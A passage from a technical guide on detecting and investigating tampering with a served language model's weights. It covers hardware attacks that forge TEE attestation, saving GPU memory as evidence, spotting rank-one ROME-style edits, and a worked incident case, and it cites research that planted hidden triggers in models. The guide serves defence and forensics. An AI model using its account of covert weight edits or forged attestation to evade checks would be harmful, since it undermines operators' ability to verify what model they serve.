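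Operators therefore have to control who can reach the machines. Customers who rent servers can ask for evidence of where their VM is running, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to establish which data centre it is in.

Researchers have also broken SEV-SNP without physical access to the server. This failure is more direct because AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect a VM from a malicious cloud host. In the Fabricked attack, disclosed in April 2026, altered startup firmware stopped the processor from setting up its memory protections properly. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a success rate of 100%. The researchers could forge attestation reports and switch on debug mode after a VM had passed attestation.

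AMD has released firmware updates for Fabricked. Since SEV-SNP reports include the firmware version, a verifier can reject any server that hasn't installed the updates. But in September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on the same part of AMD's processors. The attack let a malicious hypervisor read and modify a confidential VM's memory or forge valid reports.

### When a TEE is worth using

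The case for TEEs is that they remove many of the ways software can change a model. Wilke's dissertation examines TDX, SEV-SNP and an older Intel technology, and explains that their access restrictions are meant to stop attacks from any software outside the TEE. Without a TEE, an operator has to trust the hypervisor, the host's administrators and every device that can write to memory. Wilke also found several weaknesses in encryption that lacks integrity or freshness protection, and DDRop shows how serious the lack of freshness protection can be.

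How much these weaknesses matter depends on the threat. A company that runs its own servers in a locked data centre may worry mainly about remote intruders. They would have to get someone into the building to use DDRop, so an up-to-date TEE gives the company substantial protection. The company still has to control what runs inside the VM.

A customer who wants proof that a cloud provider is running the right model is in a weaker position. The provider controls the host's software and its staff can reach the hardware, so a dishonest provider already has everything DDRop requires. Trusting a valid attestation report therefore depends partly on trusting the provider, whose honesty the customer was trying to check. For an open model, the customer can also replay some temperature-zero requests on a trusted copy and compare the outputs, a test that doesn't rely on the provider's hardware or signatures.

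## Responding when disk and memory disagree

When a memory check fails but the file check passes, the operator needs to restore the right weights for customers but also to preserve evidence of the altered weights, which exist only in memory. Reloading the model from disk can take only minutes, but as Roy, Wang and colleagues point out in *ROBBIN* (2026), it erases all evidence of the change when it restores clean weights.

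US standards agency NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises responders to balance quick recovery against a more thorough investigation. An operator with a spare server can often do both by moving customers to it and leaving the altered server alone. Without a spare, the operator can still save the tensors that failed the check before reloading the model. Saving them usually takes seconds.

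### The order of work

1. Stop sending customers' requests to the server, but leave it powered and the serving process running.
2. Turn off anything that would restart the process automatically.
3. Save the tensors that failed, then the rest of GPU memory and the host's main memory.
4. Copy the logs, error counts and hardware settings to another machine.
5. Record exactly which model and software the server should have been running.
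6. Start the approved model on hardware that the operator trusts.

With a spare server, the last step can begin at the same time as the first.

Advice differs on when to cut the server's network connection. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warns that disconnecting a machine before saving its memory can tip off an attacker. *Incident Response*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, recommends isolating affected machines early, but saving their memory first if possible. Both warn against switching the machine off. Removing a model server from the load balancer, which shares requests among servers, keeps its wrong answers from reaching users and looks like routine maintenance. The operator can then save memory before cutting the other connections, unless the intruder is stealing data or moving to other machines.

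Some ordinary maintenance commands destroy the evidence. Many operators run their models under Kubernetes, which manages programs across a group of servers. Portland State University lists two Kubernetes commands, "cordon" and "drain", together as a way to isolate a server. Cordon stops Kubernetes from placing new programs there, but drain also removes the running ones, which would erase the altered weights from memory. Cordoning alone may not stop requests from reaching the existing process, so the operator still has to change the load balancer.

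Automatic restarts are a similar danger. Saving GPU memory can freeze the serving process for minutes, which may cause a health check to fail and trigger a restart. NVIDIA warns that ending the process during a memory dump may abort the dump.

The record of the expected version should include the model file's hash, the memory baseline, the last approved update, any adapters, and the versions of the serving software and GPU driver. Without these details, an investigator may be unable to reproduce the conversions applied to the weights. *Recommendations for Readiness to Handle Computer Security Incidents*, from Luxembourg's incident response centre CIRCL, advises responders to document everything they do and not to run antivirus software until they have collected the evidence.

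### Tools that can save GPU memory

Standard tools for saving a server's main memory, such as the open-source LiME, don't save GPU memory. The table lists the main options for saving each kind of memory.

| Method | What it saves | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The program that runs the memory check | Weights | A way to save tensors as well as hash them |
| CUDA-GDB, NVIDIA's debugger | One process's GPU memory | Permission to attach a debugger |
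| User-triggered GPU core dump | One process's GPU memory | A setting switched on before the process started |
| cuda-checkpoint with CRIU | One process's GPU and main memory | A supported driver and enough free main memory |
| LiME | All main memory | A module that matches the server's kernel |

The debugger can't attach if the server uses the strictest Yama setting. Operators who use it should enable user-triggered dumps in advance, because NVIDIA leaves them off by default.

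According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing*, a checkpoint copies a process's GPU memory into main memory and releases the GPU. CRIU, a tool that freezes Linux processes and saves them to disk, can then save the rest of the process, as described in CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing*. NVIDIA originally listed several limits, including no support for GPU memory shared between processes. Servers that split a model across GPUs often share memory this way, so operators should test the procedure before they need it.

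*CUDA Core Dump* (Kaichao You, 2025), a debugging guide from the vLLM project, recommends settings that skip the GPU's main memory, where the weights are. It calls a full dump impractical for large models because the file can reach hundreds of gigabytes. The recommended settings are enough to find the cause of a crash, but investigating altered weights requires the full dump. Eight 80-gigabyte GPUs hold 640 gigabytes, which takes a little over five minutes to save at two gigabytes per second. The dump should go to separate storage, because writing it to the server's own disk could overwrite deleted files that matter to the investigation.

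NVIDIA supports core dumps on a GPU in confidential mode only with a special setting for developer tools, so an operator of confidential VMs will probably have to save the weights with a program inside the VM. All these methods rely on the kernel or the GPU driver, so an intruder who controls either could supply a clean copy of the weights.

A dump of GPU memory is hard to interpret by itself, because nothing in it marks where one tensor ends and the next begins. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) found each tensor using the serving process's records in main memory. Their tool recovered 30 models exactly, from several versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow. The models were small by current standards, and recovering one could take nearly six hours. An operator can avoid most of the search for tensors by having the memory check log each tensor's address.

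Their study also shows why the altered copy is worth keeping. The researchers planted hidden triggers in image models and tested two ways to find them. Examining the recovered weights revealed the trigger in every altered model, while using only the models' answers revealed none and took tens of times longer.

### Comparing the saved weights with the baseline

A hash shows that a tensor has changed but not how. To find out, the investigator loads the model on a trusted machine, as for the memory baseline, and compares its weights with the saved ones.

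Counting the changed bits is a good start. In BF16, 0.5 is 3F00 in hexadecimal and −0.5 is BF00, so they differ only in the sign bit. If that is the only difference among 59 million weights, it is reasonable to suspect a memory fault.

If many weights have changed, the investigator can subtract the baseline matrix from the saved one and look for structure in the difference. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices of decreasing strength. If σ₁ is the strength of the strongest, σ₂ the next and so on, its share of the whole difference is:

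σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

For a ROME edit, which adds a single rank-one matrix, the share would be 100% without rounding. Random differences spread across the Llama 3 8B matrix from the earlier example would give a share of about 0.06%. The share needs to be read alongside the number of changed weights, because a difference in a single weight also has rank one and gives a share of 100%.

Rounding may make a true rank-one edit score slightly under 100%. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that usually rounds away and leaves the weight unchanged.

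| Difference from the baseline | Possible explanations | Useful next comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One bit in one weight | Memory fault, Rowhammer, deliberate write | The same memory location after a reload |
| Low-rank difference across one matrix | An edit such as ROME, a merged adapter | Approved adapters |
| One whole tensor, with no simple structure | Replaced tensor, failed update, two tensors swapped | The same tensor in earlier versions, and other tensors of the same shape |
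| One continuous stretch of bytes | Interrupted copy, software bug, write from a device | Transfer logs and the boundaries of memory pages |
| Nearly every tensor | Wrong version, different conversion, retrained model | Baselines for other versions and settings |

When a whole tensor differs, sorting the values in both copies can save time. If the sorted lists match, the tensor contains the same numbers in a different order, and the serving software may have stored them in another layout.

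None of these patterns proves the cause. A program that can write to the weights can flip one bit as easily as it can edit a matrix, and an intruder might flip a single bit to make the change look like a hardware fault. To identify the cause, the investigator needs evidence from outside the tensor, such as update records, library lists and device logs.

### How common accidental errors are

Hardware sometimes produces wrong results without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that these errors can bypass ECC. Google reported that they disrupted training of its Gemini models about every one to two weeks, and Meta reported six such disruptions in a 54-day training run.

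These rates come from very large clusters. Meta's run used 16,384 GPUs, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), so six incidents in 54 days is about one every 400 years per GPU. At the same rate, an eight-GPU server would have one about every 50 years, and a company with 1,000 such servers would have one about every 18 days. An accident is therefore an unlikely explanation for a mismatch on a single server, but a large operator should expect some accidental mismatches.

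The true rate is probably higher, because these are only the incidents someone noticed. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested purpose-built detectors by injecting errors into the training of two small language models. The detectors caught 71% of the errors in one model and 63% in the other, but fewer than half of the errors that affected only ten numbers.

The errors are also unevenly spread. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites an analysis in which Meta found silent corruption on about one in 1,000 machines. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) attributes some of these errors to permanent or marginal chip defects, which may cause errors only intermittently. A defective GPU is therefore likely to produce errors again, so it is useful to repeat the same work on it and on a healthy GPU and compare the results.

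Training figures don't apply directly to a model server. During training, a wrong calculation can end up in the weights. A server that only answers requests doesn't change its weights, so a wrong calculation may spoil an answer but leave the weights intact. The greater risks are an error while the server converts the weights during loading and an error in calculating the hash. A hash error would cause a false alarm.

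### A worked case

Suppose a server runs Llama 3 8B on one GPU and checks the weights in memory every ten minutes. The 14:00 check passes. At 14:10, one matrix in layer 17 fails the check and every other tensor matches. The model file's hash is correct, nobody has recorded an update, and the ECC counters look normal.

The 14:00 pass makes a wrong version or a loading error unlikely, because either should have failed every check since startup. Several explanations remain:

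| Explanation | Why it remains possible | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The check is wrong | A faulty GPU can miscalculate a hash, and the program may have read the wrong address | Save the tensor twice and hash both copies on another machine |
| Unrecorded update | Someone may have merged an adapter without logging it | Search the weight-update log and compare the difference with approved adapters |
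| Memory fault | ECC can miss some errors, and its counters can reset or stop rising | Count the changed bits and confirm that ECC was on |
| Software bug | A program may have written to the wrong place | Look for a continuous stretch of changes, then replay the requests on an isolated server |
| Code in the serving process | It can edit weights without unusual system calls | Check the loaded libraries and the source of recent GPU launches |
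| Another program or the kernel | An intruder with enough privilege can interfere with the GPU driver | Search the saved main memory for unfamiliar drivers and processes |
| A network card or other device | Endpoint logs don't record DMA writes | Check DPU and BMC logins, firmware and the IOMMU mode |

Bowen, Case and colleagues (2024), in *A step in a new direction*, provide tools for searching main memory to identify which processes used an NVIDIA GPU. They developed the tools on version 525 of NVIDIA's driver, so an investigator should test them on the version the server runs.

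At 14:12, the operator removes the server from the load balancer and saves the matrix twice. The operator hashes both copies on another machine and gets the same wrong hash, which rules out a miscalculation. The operator also confirms from the log that the program read the same address at 14:00 and 14:10.

The comparison then shows that about 50 million of the matrix's 59 million weights have changed, and that a rank-one matrix accounts for 99% of the difference. Random memory faults wouldn't produce this pattern, and a stray write from a software bug is very unlikely to. The update log has no entry for those ten minutes, and no approved adapter matches the difference.

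The remaining possible causes are code in the serving process, another program or a device. Any of these would mean that someone may control part of the system. That is enough reason to declare a security incident, keep the server isolated and move customers to clean hardware, even before the operator knows which one made the change. The operator should also check the weights on every server that shares software, a management network or credentials with the affected one.

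The change may have affected answers from just after 14:00 until 14:12, or up to 7,200 answers at ten requests per second. The saved matrix can help narrow them down, because Youssef and colleagues' methods can often identify the answer that a ROME edit inserted. The operator can then search the logs for customers who received it.

If the comparison had found one flipped bit instead, the operator could reasonably have saved the evidence, replaced the GPU and tested the old one for faults. Finding the same bit flipped on a second server would change that decision, because two independent accidents are very unlikely to flip the same bit of the same weight.

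### When a restart is not enough

Some restarts don't reload the model from its file. NVIDIA's Dynamo Snapshot starts servers faster by saving a loaded model's memory and restoring it later, sometimes on another machine. If someone altered the weights before the snapshot, every server started from it will have the altered weights. NVIDIA's GPU Memory Service keeps weights separate from the process that uses them, so restarting only the process might leave an altered copy in place. After an incident, the operator should discard these copies and load the model from a verified file.

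Even a proper reload removes only the altered weights. A malicious library, compromised firmware or a stolen administrator key could lead to the same edit again. If the change returns, where it returns helps locate the cause:

| Where the change returns | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The original server, after a clean software installation | Firmware, the DPU, the BMC or faulty hardware |
| A different server with the same software installation | Libraries, startup scripts and settings |
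| A different server with software rebuilt from trusted sources | Stolen credentials, or another compromised machine with access |

After the first change, the operator should replace credentials, including the keys for weight updates, the passwords for the BMC and DPU, and the accounts that deploy software. The operator should create the new ones on a clean machine, because an intruder who still controls the old server could steal anything typed or stored there.

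The replacement server needs a memory check as soon as it finishes loading and more at random times after that. The first check should catch an edit made during startup, but it will miss a later one, such as an edit by an intruder who waits a week before using a stolen key. The random checks should therefore continue until the investigation has found the cause. The original server should also stay out of service until then, even if its weights match after a reload.
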